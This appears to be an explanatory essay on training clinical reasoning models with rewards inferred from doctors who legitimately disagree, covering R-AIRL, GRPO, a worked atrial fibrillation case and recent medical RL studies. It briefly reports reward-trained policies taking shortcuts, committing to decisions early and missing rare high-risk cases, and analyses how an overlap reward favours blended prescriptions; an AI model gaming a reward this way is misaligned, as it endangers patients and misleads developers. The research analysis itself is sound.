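# Learning reasoning rewards from clinicians who legitimately disagree

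## Rewards, demonstrations and a case on which ten doctors differ

A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Developers can train one to read a patient's case, write out the reasoning that leads from the findings to a decision, and state the decision. One way is to collect cases that clinicians have worked through in writing, infer from them a score for good reasoning, and use that score to train the model. The usual methods for inferring the score assume that the clinicians all pursue one goal and that each case has one right answer. Both assumptions often fail in medical practice. Two competent doctors can read the same notes, choose different treatments, and each give reasons that the other accepts as relevant.

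There is no settled way to set the score when doctors disagree. One approach, from medical education, is to score students against panels of doctors who do not all agree. Computer scientists have methods for inferring goals from the behaviour of several people at once. A newer line of work, pluralistic alignment, trains models to serve several reasonable views instead of one.

### Policies, rewards and answers a program can check

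Researchers call the model in training a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If $x$ is the case and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the output, then

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}),$$

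where each factor is the probability of one token, given the case and the tokens before it, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model. A reward is a number that says how good an output is. In reinforcement learning the policy produces outputs, something scores them, and the training procedure changes $\theta$ so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The procedure works the same way wherever the number comes from, so a bad source of numbers does as much to shape the model as a good one.

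A reasoning trace is the written steps between the case and the answer. A reasoning reward scores the trace or its steps, not only the final answer. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) distinguish outcome-level rewards, given once when the output ends, from step-level rewards, given at the end of each reasoning step, and token-level rewards, given at every token. A single reward at the end of a forty-sentence trace does not show which sentences earned it.

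In mathematics and programming the number is cheap. A program can compare an answer with the known solution, or run the code against tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for reasoning as strongest where such checks exist, and adds that the check need not be perfect, only reliable enough that pushing the number up improves the real task. (Even in mathematics a correct answer in an unexpected format can fail the comparison.)

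A treatment decision, unlike an exam question, usually has no answer key. The patient's outcome can't serve as one, because a good decision can end badly and nobody observes what would have happened to the same patient on the other treatment. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, simulated the clinic so that they could check decisions exactly. They built artificial versions of three tasks (reviewing a refill request, working up an acute complaint, and adjusting a dose), each with a hidden patient state, a penalty for every question the model asks, and a hand-written formula for the value of each final action. They chose this design for experimental control, and they write that trade-offs which depend on preferences may need human judgement instead. Their simulators also leave out disagreement between clinicians. It would have entered through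 the hand-written formula, because somebody had to decide how bad one outcome is relative to another, and real doctors differ over that.

Their results also give a reason to score the reasoning as well as the answer. Training that rewarded only the final action often raised the average score, but the policy also learned to commit too early, sometimes after one question, and to fail on rare high-risk cases. Extra reward for questions that reduced uncertainty improved the diagnostic policy in three training runs. The test set for that task had only two high-risk cases, so it is hard to judge how large the danger is. The mechanism is plausible, though, because a policy that reaches the right action by a shortcut gets the same reward as one that checked.

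### Copying experts, or inferring what they value

Where no checker exists, developers can turn to demonstrations. A demonstration is a worked example by an expert, containing the case, the written reasoning and the decision. The plainest way to use a pile of them is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the policy to make the experts' own words as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^E_t \mid x, y^E_{<t})\right],$$

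with $y^E$ for the expert's trace and $y^E_{<t}$ for the part of it that comes before token $t$. This is copying, and it often works well. Its weakness, as Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, appears once the model's own writing leaves the paths that the experts took. The model has learned what experts write after expert sentences. It has no explicit means of comparing possible next steps after a sentence that no expert would have written, or of recovering from it. Copying also leaves the developer without a score to apply to new traces.

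Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. Fanconi and colleagues apply IRL to written reasoning in medicine and other subjects. However, many rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every choice optimal, so it is consistent with any expert's behaviour.

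The maximum-entropy model, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues brought to IRL in 2008, narrows this down by saying how reward turns into choice. An expert facing case $x$ picks option $y$ with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp R(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp R(x,y')}.$$

Options with higher rewards are more likely to be chosen, but experts still sometimes choose worse ones. One extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of a choice by about 2.7. Only differences in reward matter, so adding ten to every reward changes no probability. The name comes from the derivation. Among all the distributions that match the experts' average behaviour on the modeller's chosen features, this one is the most spread out, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. Fitting the model means finding the $R$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. Because the formula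 has a single $R$, the model in its basic form treats a group of experts as one person who chooses a little unpredictably.

Murphy and Saenz, like Fanconi and colleagues, use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train the policy on the reward. GRPO draws several outputs from the policy for the same case and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's spread, and makes above-average outputs more likely and below-average ones less likely. If every output in the group has the same score, the reward does not change the policy.

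### The ten-clinician case

The following case and its clinicians are invented, but the medical evidence around it is real. A patient with atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, has just had a gastrointestinal bleed while taking an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting. The bleeding has stopped and the drug is on hold. Ten clinicians read the same notes and independently decide what to do about the anticoagulant.

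| Plan | What the clinician does | Clinicians who choose it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Restarts the anticoagulant after one week | 5 |
| B | Restarts it after four weeks | 3 |
| C | Refers the patient for closure of the left atrial appendage | 2 |
| D | Restarts it today at twice the usual dose | 0 |

All ten clinicians must weigh the risk of a stroke against the risk of more bleeding. In atrial fibrillation, blood can pool in the heart's upper chambers and clot, and a clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke. Jad Allah, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Resumption of Direct Oral Anticoagulants After Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Atrial Fibrillation*, put the risk of such a stroke at nearly five times that of people with a normal rhythm. The anticoagulant lowers this risk but makes bleeding worse. Joglar (2024), in *2023 Guideline for the Diagnosis and Management of Atrial Fibrillation*, summarises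 ten cohort studies of patients who bled from the gut on these drugs. Of those who restarted, 10.1% bled again, compared with 5.3% of those who stopped for good. Clots occurred in 6.3% compared with 10.6%, and 21.3% died compared with 31%. The gap in deaths probably overstates the benefit of restarting, because doctors are more likely to withhold the drug from sicker patients, a bias that Jad Allah and colleagues flag in one of the larger cohorts. Still, the figures favour restarting for most patients, and eight of the ten clinicians do restart, though they differ over when.

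The five who choose A worry most that a clot will form while the patient is off the drug, and they expect a treated bleeding site to have healed enough after seven days. Several studies in the guideline support this choice, finding that one week is the best interval for warfarin-type drugs. *Multidisciplinary Expert Guidance for the Management of Severe Bleeding on Oral Anticoagulation* cites a cohort of 948 patients in which restarting at 7, 14 or 21 days made no apparent difference to rebleeding.

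B's supporters fear a second bleed before the gut has healed. They too have a study in the guideline, one that put the best time to restart warfarin-type drugs between three and six weeks after an upper gastrointestinal bleed. They can also cite a meta-analysis, *Effectiveness and safety of oral anticoagulant therapy in patients with atrial fibrillation*, which pooled three studies and found 43% more rebleeding among patients who restarted within 30 days than among those who restarted later, with no clear difference in strokes. But four weeks is 28 days, so B falls in the early group, like A, and the finding supports waiting in general more than it supports B.

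No randomised trial supports either date. Jad Allah and colleagues reviewed ten studies of the newer anticoagulants, covering 68,611 patients whose restart times ranged from under a week to several months, and found too few direct comparisons of timing to identify a best window. The pooled analyses they reviewed found no significant rise in rebleeding from restarting these newer drugs, unlike the doubling in the older cohorts. A well-read clinician could therefore choose A or B, depending on which studies' patients seem most like this one and which of the two harms seems worse.

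Plan C is meant to avoid the trade-off. Most of the dangerous clots form in the left atrial appendage, a small pouch off one of the heart's upper chambers, and a specialist can seal it with a device passed up through a vein. The patient may then be able to stop long-term anticoagulants. Under the guideline, closure is reasonable when a patient can't take those drugs for an irreversible reason. The guideline supports it less strongly as an option for patients at high risk of bleeding who prefer it. Long-term anticoagulation is still reasonable under the guideline if doctors can treat the cause of a gut bleed. The case for C therefore depends on what caused the bleed and on what the patient wants.

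Newer trials have made C harder to defend as a default. Karakasis, Tzeis and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term efficacy and safety of left atrial appendage closure vs. oral anticoagulation*, pooled six trials with 7,004 patients. Closure halved bleeding unrelated to the procedure but raised the risk of a clot-caused stroke or a clot lodging elsewhere in the body by 41%. It made no significant difference to major bleeding or deaths. The two most recent trials had different results. CHAMPION-AF enrolled patients who could take anticoagulants long term, and the American College of Cardiology's *CHAMPION-AF* (2026) reports that closure did about as well as the drugs on strokes, clots and cardiovascular deaths. CLOSURE-AF enrolled older patients at high risk of both stroke and bleeding, who look more like the invented patient. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Catheter-Based LAAO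 vs. Medical Therapy in High-Risk AF* (2026), strokes, clots, major bleeds and deaths together came to 16.8 per 100 patient-years with closure and 13.3 with medical treatment, so the trial failed to show that closure was no worse.

Patients also generally need clot-preventing drugs for a time after closure, as Vuković, Bečić and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical Outcomes and Postprocedural Antithrombotic Management After Left Atrial Appendage Occlusion*. They conclude that the net benefit of closure for people who have bled from the gut remains unproven, though they regard it as an option for selected patients. A clinician who thinks that this patient will bleed again on any long-term anticoagulant has a reasonable argument for C.

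No such argument supports D, which is an error. The patient has only just stopped bleeding, and a larger dose makes further bleeding more likely. In the trial of the anticoagulant edoxaban that Joglar tabulates, the rate of gastrointestinal bleeding was 1.51% a year on 60 mg and 0.82% on 30 mg. Fear of stroke could justify restarting early, but not doubling the dose on the day of a bleed.

Of the ten clinicians, five chose A, three chose B, two chose C and none chose D. The maximum-entropy model that best fits these choices places A's reward above B's by $\ln(5/3) \approx 0.51$ and B's above C's by $\ln(3/2) \approx 0.41$. It pushes D's reward down without limit unless the developer adds a floor. These rewards reflect only how popular each plan was, so the developer cannot use them to tell a worse plan from one that suits clinicians with a less common view of the risks. Zero votes don't prove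 that a plan is wrong either. If one in ten clinicians in the wider profession favoured some sound fifth plan, a random panel of ten would include none of those clinicians about 35% of the time.

The resulting policy depends on how the developer uses the numbers. A policy that copied the ten decisions perfectly would pick A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. One that maximised the fitted reward would always pick A. An answer key like those that work in mathematics, with A as the correct entry, would score A at 1 and everything else at 0. Waiting a month (B), which three clinicians chose, and referring (C), which two chose, would then score the same as a double dose on the day of a bleed (D). Scoring A, B and C equally would avoid that, but would discard the fact that A had the most support. The developer still has to decide what reward to give each of the four options.

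## How a reasoning reward is learned, and what conflicting experts do to it

Fanconi and colleagues use a second network to make that decision. Their method, Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (R-AIRL), trains this network, called a critic, to distinguish good traces from bad ones and converts its output into the reward, so nobody has to specify what a four-week wait is worth compared with a one-week wait. But the critic needs traces already sorted into good and bad, and the sorting rule largely determines what happens when experts differ.

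### Sorting the traces

R-AIRL builds on adversarial imitation, in which two networks train against each other:

$$\max_\phi \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y^E}\left[R_\phi(y^E)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R_\phi(y)\right].$$

Here $R_\phi$ is a trace's average reward, and $\phi$ and $\theta$ are the adjustable numbers in the critic and the policy. Each critic update widens the gap between the scores of the experts' traces and the policy's, and each policy update closes it again by making high-scoring traces more likely.

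The obvious way to train such a critic is to label every expert trace good and every policy trace bad. The critic can then succeed on style alone, because experts and language models differ in phrasing, length and layout. Fanconi and colleagues sort mainly by answer instead. Each case in their training set comes with one expert trace $y^E$. If $O(y)$ is the final answer of trace $y$, the good and bad sets are

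$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{pos}} = \{y^E\} \cup \{y \sim \pi_\theta : O(y) = O(y^E)\},$$
$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{neg}} = \{y \sim \pi_\theta : O(y) \neq O(y^E)\} \cup \{\text{corrupted versions of } y^E\}.$$

The policy's own writing now appears in both sets, so the critic can't reject a trace just for reading like a language model's. The corrupted versions keep the expert's style but add errors, so the critic also can't accept a trace just for reading like the expert's. For school arithmetic problems, a program flips plus and minus signs, alters numbers, or replaces the final answer with an earlier figure. For medical questions, ChatGPT-5.2 receives the correct reasoning and answer and writes a plausible argument for each of the other options.

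Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that this sorting is crude. It can pass bad reasoning that reached the right answer and punish a trace that was mostly right. But the method depends on it. When they trained a small model on arithmetic, the policy solved 31% of the test problems without answer matching and 56% with it. Adding the corrupted traces left the 56% almost unchanged, though it made the critic better at ranking correct traces above incorrect ones.

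### From labels to a reward

To build the critic, Fanconi and colleagues take the same language model and swap its last layer for one that outputs a single number per token. From that number comes $D_\phi(y_t)$, the estimated probability that the trace belongs to the good set, given the case and the text up to token $t$. Training pushes $D_\phi$ towards 1 on good traces and towards 0 on bad ones. The reward is the logit, or log-odds, of that probability:

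$$r_\phi(y_t) = \ln \frac{D_\phi(y_t)}{1 - D_\phi(y_t)}.$$

A probability of 0.5 gives a reward of 0, a probability of 0.9 gives about 2.2, and a probability of 0.1 gives about −2.2.

The critic can score a reasoning trace at three levels of detail. With sparse rewards, it scores only the last token, and that score applies to the whole trace. With interval rewards, it scores every fifteenth token, and each score also covers the tokens just before it. With dense rewards, it scores every token separately, which gives the most detail. On arithmetic traces with one planted error, the sharpest drop in dense reward fell within seven tokens of the error 55% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, compared with a little over 30% by chance. But dense rewards are harder to train on. One model reached 85.8% on arithmetic with sparse rewards and only 38.4% with dense ones, which Fanconi and colleagues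 attribute to noise from the critic's token-by-token mistakes.

The policy then learns by GRPO, in groups of eight traces per case. A trace's score is the average of its token rewards, and the update treats every token in the trace alike, so the policy receives one number per trace even when the rewards are dense. The critic also keeps training, with three updates per policy update, because the traces it scores keep changing. Fanconi and colleagues also store old traces for the critic to train on again, and cap the size of the reward.

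### The medical results

The medical test used MedReason, a set of exam questions with worked reasoning, with about 7,000 questions for training and 1,000 for evaluation. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam and Indian medical entrance exams. The table gives the percentage of test questions each trained model answered correctly on one attempt.

| Starting model | Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | R-AIRL, sparse | R-AIRL, interval | Reward from the answer key |
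|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 69.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 71.8 |

On medicine, R-AIRL did slightly better than fine-tuning on two models and slightly worse on the third, but each figure is uncertain by two points or more either way, so the two methods are hard to tell apart. On arithmetic, sparse R-AIRL beat fine-tuning by about 14 points or more on every model. Training directly on the answer key did best throughout, as expected when an answer key exists.

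A developer can also use the learned reward to sample 16 traces for a question, score them all, and keep the best. On MedReason, this reranking beat a random choice among the same 16 traces by 0.1 to 5.8 percentage points across three models and three reward densities. Four of the nine gains were one point or less, and those above five points all came from Llama.

None of this tests disagreement between experts. Language models wrote the MedReason demonstrations, doctors checked their quality, and each question has one answer marked correct. A critic trained on such data gets no examples of two experts choosing differently on the same case.

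### What the critic learns from ten clinicians

Suppose a developer applied R-AIRL to the patient with the gut bleed. Each time the case comes up in training, the procedure draws one of the ten clinicians at random as the paired expert. Consider only traces that the policy writes, and suppose the critic can predict nothing about a label beyond what the plan reveals. A trace that ends in a plan chosen by a share $p$ of the clinicians then lands in the good set with probability $p$ and in the bad set with probability $1-p$. If the critic outputs $D$ for such traces, its average loss is

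$$-p \ln D - (1-p)\ln(1-D).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $D = p$. The ideal critic therefore outputs the probability that a randomly drawn clinician would agree, and the reward is the log-odds of that probability, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

| Plan | Share of clinicians | R-AIRL reward | Gap below A | Gap below A in the maximum-entropy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, restart after one week | 0.5 | ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 | 0 | 0 |
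| B, restart after four weeks | 0.3 | ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| C, refer for closure | 0.2 | ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| D, double dose today | 0 | no lower limit | no limit | no limit |

The less popular a defensible plan is, the more the reward penalises it, on a log-odds scale. The gaps between plans' rewards are also wider than in the maximum-entropy model, which compares plans with each other, because R-AIRL compares each plan with all the others combined. Every vote for A or C therefore also counts against B.

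In a group of eight traces where five choose A, two choose B and one chooses C, the average reward is −0.39 and the standard deviation is 0.52. After standardisation, each A trace scores +0.74, each B trace −0.89 and the C trace −1.92. The update makes A more likely and B and C less likely, so the next group will probably contain more A. Unless something else constrains the policy, this continues until the policy always recommends A. Reranking has the same effect without any training, because it selects an A trace whenever the sample contains one.

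Plan D's reward has to be capped, and the size of the cap matters here. With a cap of 1, plan C, a referral that two competent clinicians made, receives −1, the same reward as plan D, a dangerous overdose. On arithmetic, by contrast, caps between 1 and 10 in either direction gave fairly similar accuracy.

### What the simplification leaves out

The calculation ignored the expert traces, which always count as good, and the corrupted traces, which always count as bad. The expert traces help minority plans, because three times in ten the good set gains an argument for B from a clinician. The corruption procedure works against them. Whenever the paired clinician chose A, it would write a plausible argument for B and label it bad, since B counts as a wrong option. If the critic can't tell the sources apart, and one expert trace and one corrupted trace per rejected option enter with equal weight,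 the two effects cancel exactly. With $q$ for the rate at which the policy writes a plan and $w$ for the weight of the added traces, the odds are

$$\frac{p\,(q+w)}{(1-p)(q+w)} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the critic can distinguish the policy's writing from the rest, the original calculation applies unchanged to the policy's traces. R-AIRL also trains the critic on balanced samples of good and bad traces. This balancing adds the same constant to every reward, and GRPO subtracts it, as long as no reward hits the cap.

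A bigger difference between the calculation and practice is that most patients have only one treating clinician in the record. If that clinician chose B for this patient, every A trace for the case gets a bad label, even though most clinicians would choose A. A real critic will partly memorise the case, which favours the plan of whoever was on duty, and partly learn from many similar patients, which moves it towards the shares in the table.

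The calculation also scored a trace only by its plan. A critic that scores tokens before the plan appears has to estimate which plan will follow. Suppose that after the sentence "the main danger is a stroke", the policy chooses plan A 80% of the time, B 15% and C 5%. The chance of matching a random clinician is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.455, for a reward of −0.18. Suppose that after "the main danger is another bleed", it chooses A 20% of the time, B 50% and C 30%. The chance falls to 0.31 and the reward to −0.80. Both sentences are reasonable views of this patient, but the second gets a lower reward because it tends to lead to plans that fewer clinicians choose. This is a worse problem for a reasoning reward than for one that scores only answers.

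Developers can soften the pull towards A with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2026) gives the formula for the best policy under such a penalty, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $\exp(R/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. If the starting model picks A, B and C equally often, the best policy picks them roughly 60%, 25% and 15% of the time with $\beta = 1$, but picks A more than 99.9% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. GRPO rescales rewards, so these figures are only a guide, but a weak penalty clearly wouldn't stop the model from almost always picking A.

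Cai and colleagues also propose a related method, RARO, which they tested on number puzzles, mathematics and poetry, but not on medicine. Its critic receives an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, and must pick out the expert's or declare a tie. The policy earns the full reward if the critic picks wrongly and part of it for a tie. In principle, this would encourage the policy to match the ten clinicians' 50%, 30% and 20% split. If the policy always chose A, the critic could identify the expert in every pair where the answers differed, and the policy would earn nothing from those pairs. Matching the split removes that clue. R-AIRL's pull towards the majority therefore comes from sorting by answer, which Fanconi and colleagues introduced to stop the critic from judging style. A developer can't simply drop that rule, given how far accuracy fell without it. RARO doesn't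 use the rule, but nobody has shown that it keeps a mix of clinical opinions in practice.

### Herbal prescriptions from one to twenty physicians

Two experiments published in October 2026 trained models on real physicians' decisions. Neither used R-AIRL, but both rewarded agreement with one physician's record. Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Lingdan-V2*, trained models to write prescriptions in traditional Chinese medicine, where a prescription combines many herbs. The reward was

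$$r = 0.9\,r_{\text{pres}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{length}}, \qquad r_{\text{pres}} = \frac{2m}{n_{\text{pred}} + n_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $m$ is the number of herbs that the model's prescription shares with the physician's, and $n_{\text{pred}}$ and $n_{\text{ref}}$ are the numbers of herbs in each. The format term checks the layout and the length term penalises very long outputs. Neither doses nor the quality of the reasoning entered the reward.

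The training worked by its own measure, raising the largest model's average overlap with the physician's prescription from 35.1 to 52.8 out of 100 on 4,348 records of patients with digestive complaints. But when Hua and colleagues compared training pools with cases from 1, 5, 10 and 20 physicians, the reward rose less the more physicians a pool included. Four further runs with ten physicians, under different training settings, fluctuated and made little lasting progress. Hua and colleagues conclude that physicians' differing habits make the reward inconsistent. Their final training set used cases from six of the more than 40 physicians who had contributed.

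The formula explains some of this. Suppose two physicians would each prescribe ten herbs for the same patient, with five in common, and the reference prescription is equally likely to come from either. A model that copies one of them scores 1 half the time and 0.5 otherwise, averaging 0.75. No prescription can average 1, so the reward has to level off lower than it would with a single physician. The highest average comes from prescribing all fifteen herbs that either physician used, which scores 2 × 10/(15 + 10) = 0.8 against both. The reward is therefore higher for a blend that neither physician wrote than for either of the real prescriptions. Hua and colleagues do not report such blending. Their model did name about twice as many herbs after training, but its earlier prescriptions had been about half as long as the physicians'.

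Comparing the pools can't show how much of the difference comes from disagreement, because different physicians also see different patients. Twenty physicians probably see a wider range of complaints than one, and those cases would be harder to learn even if all twenty would have treated each patient identically. The curves also show reward on each pool's own training cases, so a high curve for one physician may mean only that the physician's habits are easy to predict. Testing all four policies on the same new patients would help, and having several physicians prescribe for each patient would help more.

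Traditional Chinese medicine adds a further difficulty because its prescriptions vary so much between physicians. Hua and colleagues report that physicians differ in how they interpret a syndrome, which formula they modify and which herbs they add. They call this variety clinically reasonable but did not test whether it was. The experiment is decent evidence that pooling physicians can weaken a reward of this kind, but it gives little idea of how large the effect would be in a field such as cardiology, where trials and guidelines narrow the choices.

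### Colon cancer plans scored against one oncologist

Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, gave partial credit for defensible alternatives. They used the records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco, with 665 for training, 143 for validation and 142 for testing. The model starts with a one-line summary of the patient, has five turns in which to request facts from the record, and must then recommend a first treatment. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 acts as judge and compares the whole exchange with the plan and reasons in the treating oncologist's notes. It gives three scores from 0 to 5, which combine as

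$$r = \frac{r_{\text{info}} + r_{\text{regimen}} + r_{\text{reason}}}{15} - 0.2 \cdot \mathbb{1}_{\text{format error}} - 0.4 \cdot \mathbb{1}_{\text{no recommendation}}.$$

The information score rewards asking for what the decision requires and stopping once the answers suffice. The reasoning score rewards using the facts correctly to justify the plan. For the regimen (the choice of drugs), a 5 requires an exact match with good support. The judge's instructions list CAPOX and FOLFOX, two standard chemotherapy combinations, as clinically equivalent, but the judge must still deduct slightly if the model substitutes one for the other without justifying its choice. A non-equivalent regimen of the right class scores 2, one of the wrong class scores 1, and a dangerous one scores 0.

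This penalizes disagreement less than R-AIRL's labels do, because an equivalent plan keeps most of its credit. But two oncologists may weigh strength and side effects differently for the same patient and choose regimens that aren't equivalent. Each could defend the choice, yet each would lose marks when scored against the other's notes. The reasoning score would take off more marks, because the judge also checks which facts the treating oncologist relied on.

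Training raised the average reward of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 0.339 to 0.571 with GRPO and to 0.609 with GDPO, a variant that standardises each score separately before adding them. This lets GDPO distinguish a weak regimen from weak questioning even when the totals match. GPT-5.2 scored 0.512 without special training. It ran out of turns before making a recommendation in 17% of attempts, compared with 1% for the GDPO model, and the penalty for this accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.10 difference between their scores. GPT-5.2 did slightly better on information and reasoning, but it was also the judge. Chen and colleagues ran each training set-up only once.

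They also had four oncologists work through 34 of the test cases under the same rules, with each case going to one oncologist.

| Who planned the treatment | Overall reward | Information (0–5) | Regimen (0–5) | Reasoning (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologists | 0.573 | 3.00 | 2.91 | 2.68 |
| Llama with GDPO | 0.600 | 2.93 | 3.38 | 2.80 |
| Llama with GRPO | 0.537 | 2.65 | 3.21 | 2.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.544 | 2.97 | 2.95 | 3.00 |

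Chen and colleagues call this suggestive, given the small number of cases. The oncologists' own scores may be the most useful figures in the study. Qualified specialists averaged less than 3 out of 5 for their choice of drugs when judged against another specialist's decision. Legitimate disagreement could explain this, and so could the artificial setting, in which nobody could examine the patient and the search tool returned the nearest available fact when the record lacked the one requested. The GDPO model's lead on the regimen is also ambiguous. The model may have learned to choose better treatments or learned which treatments this hospital's oncologists tend to choose, and the reward can't distinguish the two.

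In an appendix, Chen and colleagues checked for differences between physicians by comparing the models separately on the patients of the three oncologists with the most test patients (47, 33 and 23). The GDPO model scored higher than GPT-5.2 in all three groups, by averages of 0.100, 0.063 and 0.096, but only the first difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They found no sign that the size of the lead depended on the physician, though with groups this small they could easily have missed a modest dependence. The GDPO model's reward did vary, at 0.627, 0.550 and 0.644. GPT-5.2, which had no training on these records, also scored lowest on the second oncologist's patients, so those cases may have been harder or their notes less clear.

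Chen and colleagues make the same point about their data. A hospital's records may mix several styles of practice, so adding patients can also add ways of reasoning for the model to imitate. But each oncologist in the records treated different patients, which makes it hard to tell differences in style from differences in cases. Separating the two requires comparing physicians' decisions on the same or closely matched patients.

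## Telling legitimate disagreement from error, noise and missing information

A developer would not want to preserve every difference between clinicians, even when they read identical notes, because one may have misread a blood test and another may have been tired. A disagreement is legitimate only if the clinicians are competent to handle the case, have the same information, and can each defend their choice with reasons the others accept as relevant.

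Clinicians can accept a reason as relevant without agreeing with the conclusion it supports. For example, a clinician who would restart the anticoagulant after one week (plan A) can grant that a second bleed matters and still think that a colleague who waits four weeks (plan B) worries about it too much. For the disagreement to be real, the reasons must also have led to the choice, which excludes someone who picks a plan at random and finds a good argument for it afterwards.

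Votes can split the same way for other reasons. The table gives an example of each for the patient with the gut bleed.

| Source of difference | Example |
|---|---|
| Error | A clinician misreads the kidney test and chooses a dose that the patient can't clear |
| Noise | A clinician who chose A on Monday chooses B on Friday from the same notes |
| Different information | One clinician remembers from an earlier visit that the patient often falls |
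| Different skill | One clinician can't tell from the endoscopy report how fast the bleeding site will heal |
| Legitimate disagreement | Two clinicians accept the same figures, but one thinks a stroke far worse than a bleed |

### Being wrong and being unreasonable

Any of the ten clinicians would recognise Plan D, the double dose, as an error. Other errors are harder to classify because a competent clinician can be reasonable and still be wrong.

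English judges have had to separate legitimate disagreement from error. In the High Court's *Brady v Southend University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2020), doctors had thought a mass on a patient's abdominal scans was fatty tissue that had lost its blood supply. The patient argued that it was an infection and that they should have taken a tissue sample. The judge noted that a diagnosis from a scan is usually either right or wrong, whereas experts who differ over treatment may in a sense both be right. He therefore treated what the scans showed as a question of fact, and asked separately whether the doctors had been negligent. He also asked whether responsible doctors would have supported the decisions about further tests.

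A developer could divide a reasoning trace in the same way, separating factual claims such as "The ulcer has stopped bleeding", which another endoscopy may settle, from recommendations such as "So we should wait four weeks", which have no such check. A reward that scores individual steps could then penalise a misread endoscopy without penalising the plan. Some factual disagreements stay legitimate for a time, though. Two clinicians who disagree about whether this ulcer will heal within seven days can't both be right, but on day one their colleagues may be unable to tell which is wrong.

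### Noise, and variation that only looks like noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their 2021 book *Noise*, describe several kinds of unwanted variation in professional judgement. Suppose the average clinician would wait 14 days before restarting this patient's drug, but one clinician says 28. Perhaps this clinician generally waits 5 days longer than colleagues do (level noise), adds 6 for this particular patient (pattern noise), and adds another 3 today that would be absent on most days (occasion noise). In symbols, the answer of clinician $i$ for patient $j$ on occasion $k$ is

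$$y_{ijk} = \mu_j + a_i + b_{ij} + e_{ijk},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average answer for the patient and the other terms are level, pattern and occasion noise. If those three terms vary independently, their variances add up to the total variance between answers about one patient.

Calling all of this noise treats it as unwanted, though two of the three terms could be legitimate disagreement. The 5 days could come from a considered view that doctors underrate bleeding, and the 6 days from something about this patient that the clinician could explain and colleagues would take seriously. Only the 3 days have no reason behind them. A developer who averages away all three terms also loses any legitimate disagreement.

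*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) applied this scheme to 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answer met a written criterion. It attributed 2.4% of the variance to physicians' general leniency, 15.8% to the choice of criterion, and the other 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise. This overstates the noise because the model has no term for the individual chatbot answer, so differences in quality between answers are counted as noise. Physicians judging the same answer split on 22.5% of cases, which implies a variance between physicians of about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. Roughly a fifth of the total variance must therefore come from these differences between answers. The study also couldn't separate pattern from occasion noise, because no physician judged the same case twice.

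### Missing facts and unequal skill

Missing information can easily look like a difference of opinion. Physicians had separately sorted the questions in part of the same dataset by type of uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas found disagreement on 28.0% of cases when the question lacked context or was ambiguous, 13.4% when the uncertainty was purely medical, meaning that no further detail would remove it, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty.

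This is good evidence that missing information causes disagreement, though the categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. It is weaker evidence that hard medical questions do not cause it, because the physicians were grading answers rather than choosing treatments. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a chatbot was right to call the choice uncertain.

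Clinicians who have the same facts can still differ in their skill at interpreting them. A gastroenterologist may see from an endoscopy report that a bleeding site will heal quickly, while a general physician reading it can't tell, so the gastroenterologist's view of the timing should count for more. Clinicians also differ in their skill at carrying out a treatment. One whose hospital closes the left atrial appendage every week has a better reason to choose plan C than one whose hospital does it twice a year, and each may be right for their own patients. The case description should therefore include the hospital's experience with the procedure.

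### Disagreeing about the evidence or about what matters

Some legitimate disagreements are about what the evidence shows, and others are about how much each outcome matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that waiting four weeks instead of one raises this patient's risk of a stroke by 0.5 percentage points and lowers the risk of another bleed by 1.5 points. If $h$ is the harm of each event, waiting is better when

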